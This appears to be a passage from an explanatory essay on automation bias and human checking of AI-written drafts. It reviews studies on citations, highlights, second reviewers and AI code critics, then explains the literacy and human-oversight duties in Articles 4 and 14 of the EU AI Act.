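*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources helped more than explanations. In its first study, people thought aloud while using a language model to answer factual questions. Explanations, contradictions within them, and sources all affected how much people relied on the answers. In a controlled experiment with 308 people that then varied these features, sources raised reliance only on correct answers, and contradictions in an explanation could reduce reliance on a wrong answer. Sources are therefore one of the few remedies with evidence that they help people tell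 right answers from wrong ones, rather than just making people more suspicious.

Citation links can mislead readers who don't open them. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues found that about a quarter of the citations in four AI search tools did not support the sentence they were attached to. Today's tools are probably better, but a reader still has to open the source, or trust that someone else has, to know whether it supports the sentence.

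Pointing to real evidence can even make a wrong answer more convincing. *HoT* (2025) tested a method that highlights the facts in a question and the places where an AI answer uses them. Sixty-three students each judged whether ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. The highlights made judging faster, but they also tended to make students believe that an answer was right. With highlights, students recognized 84% of the correct answers but only 55% of the wrong ones, hardly better than guessing.

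This may be because the highlights show that the number 12 in a calculation came from the problem, but not whether the calculation should have multiplied by it. Similarly, a lawyer can follow a link to a real judgment, see the right names at the top, and miss that the court decided the opposite of what the draft claims. Linking to the exact sentence that supports a claim would help more than linking to a 60-page document, and would make it more obvious when no such sentence exists.

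### Second readers and automated checkers

If one reader catches 70% of errors and a second catches 70% of the rest, together they miss only 9%. But the second reader may miss many of the same errors as the first. For example, if nobody can detect an invented figure without the writer's records, adding more readers who don't have those records won't help catch it.

People may also check less when they know somebody else is checking. If each of two readers catches only 50% of the errors because they are relying on the other, together they catch 75%, barely more than one careful reader. If each catches less than about 45%, the pair does worse than the one careful reader. This may partly explain why students working in pairs, and pilots in crews of two, were no better at catching automation errors than people on their own.

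The same thing can happen when the other checker is a machine. In *Lean Back or Lean In?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch had 42 people look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half saw boards that a robot had already inspected. On boards where the robot had missed defects, the people who worked with it found 3.3 on average, while those who worked alone found 4.2. Both groups spent about the same time and examined about as much of each board. The researchers described this as looking without seeing, much as in the Berlin experiments.

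Automated checkers can be very good at finding errors. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models trained to criticise code found more bugs than the people paid to review it. The models also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a reviewer to break working code. People working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so in this case they helped mostly by rejecting false alarms.

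A writer who uses such a checker still has to decide whether to believe each warning, and may treat text without warnings as correct, as users of the spelling checker seem to have done. The danger is greatest when the checker draws on the same faulty source as the draft, as in *Mata v. Avianca*. A program that looks up each citation in a legal database is much better, even if it can't assess the argument, because it uses evidence that the other checker lacked. It could also list what it did not check, such as whether each quotation is accurate, so that a person knows where to look.

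### Better controls or longer explanations

Rismani and colleagues suggest, based on the cover-letter experiment, that designers may need to focus less on explaining in depth how a system works and more on giving people good ways to interact with it. Their examples include showing the quality of suggestions, prompting writers to reflect, and pointing out alternatives. They also mention brief explanations of particular outputs and simple signs of uncertainty.

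Some of this agrees with evidence from other experiments, but the cover-letter experiment didn't test it. Everyone used the same controls and only the videos differed, so a weak result for the longer explanation isn't evidence that the controls help.

The interviews provide some indirect support, since participants credited the platform's features for their sense of control. But a person can feel in control and still overlook an error. These writers already had five alternatives on the screen and could delete anything with a keystroke, yet both groups still accepted faulty suggestions. Being able to reject a suggestion helps only if the writer notices something wrong with it. Of the controls Rismani and colleagues propose, those that draw attention to a doubtful passage therefore seem more likely to improve oversight than those that add options.

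An experiment could settle this fairly easily. Every writer would watch the same video, and the researchers would randomly vary whether the assistant marked doubtful claims, linked them to the writer's CV, or did neither. They would plant false claims as well as wrong verbs, and count how many true claims the writers removed.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act includes understanding of AI systems among its safeguards. The two most relevant articles distinguish between a provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses one.

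Article 4 originally obliged providers and deployers to make sure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI has softened this duty. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff", and of others who use AI on their behalf. They must consider what these people already know and where they will use the system, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

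The European Parliament and Council explain in the recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that a strict duty would not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller companies. The literacy duty has applied since 2 February 2025, but according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, six days after the weaker version took effect.

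This duty covers ordinary writing assistants at work. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms in *AI literacy* that it applies to organisations of any size that use general-purpose systems such as chatbots. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are not deployers under the definitions reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, so someone writing a job application at home would normally have no such duty, and nobody would have to train them.

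Article 14 is more demanding, but it applies only to high-risk systems. Its text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do so must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
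- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely

For systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

These rules do not apply yet. The amendments postponed those for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an Annex III system already on the market by 2 December 2027 will generally be covered only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

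An ordinary writing assistant doesn't fall under Article 14, which will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* notes that Annex III covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement, and a system is high-risk if its intended use is on the list. Helping someone write a job application letter isn't on the list, but screening applicants for an employer is.

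Even within the listed areas, a tool that only improves the wording of a finished document may be exempt. Recital 53, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, gives such a tool as an example of a system that may not materially influence a decision, though the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. The reasoning is sound for a program that corrects a verb but weaker for one that rewrites paragraphs, because a change of wording can turn "moderate" into "severe". A system that drafts the substance of a document for a listed purpose would be harder to exempt on this ground.

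### Is understanding a good safeguard to require?

Under Article 14 of the Act, people need to understand a system's capacities and limitations, which is closer to knowing how a language model fails than to knowing how it works. The evidence favours this approach. People who had practised with an aid's failures caught more of them later, and lessons about recognisable errors look more promising than lessons about the mechanism. A duty to explain limitations might also have helped the pilots at San Francisco, who misunderstood their automatic throttle.

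The duty about automation bias has much weaker support. Training about the bias reduced only commission errors among students and had no effect on professional pilots. Awareness is also hard to verify, since someone who can define automation bias correctly may still approve a bad draft. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the deployer decides how many cases an overseer must handle in an hour.

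Besides understanding, Article 14 of the Act requires suitable interface tools and a real power to override the system, and it allows for measures that the provider builds in. Source links, marks on doubtful passages and a realistic workload could all be part of compliance. The rule about biometric matches requires each person to verify the match separately, which is when a second checker helps most.

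Article 4 relies much more on training, and it is the only one of the two that applies to most writing assistants. An organisation can comply without finding out whether its staff catch more errors. The German regulator recommends keeping records of training and evaluating it regularly. Its suggested content covers the basics and history of AI, the technology (including language models), risks, law and the technical side of the system in use. The list isn't binding, and organisations may add to it, but it doesn't mention practice in finding errors. A course built from it could easily resemble the longer video in the cover-letter experiment.

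The evidence therefore supports a duty to tell people where a system fails and to give them the time and means to check its output. It gives little support to accepting a course on AI as proof that they will check. A regulator or employer who wanted proof could put known errors into drafts, then count how many of the errors people catch and how many correct passages they reject. Airport security does something similar by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Bainbridge opposed deliberate failures in a working plant because operators would stop trusting the computer. There is also a risk that a planted error in a real letter might reach its recipient. Using practice drafts reduces both problems, but people who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than they do in their ordinary work.
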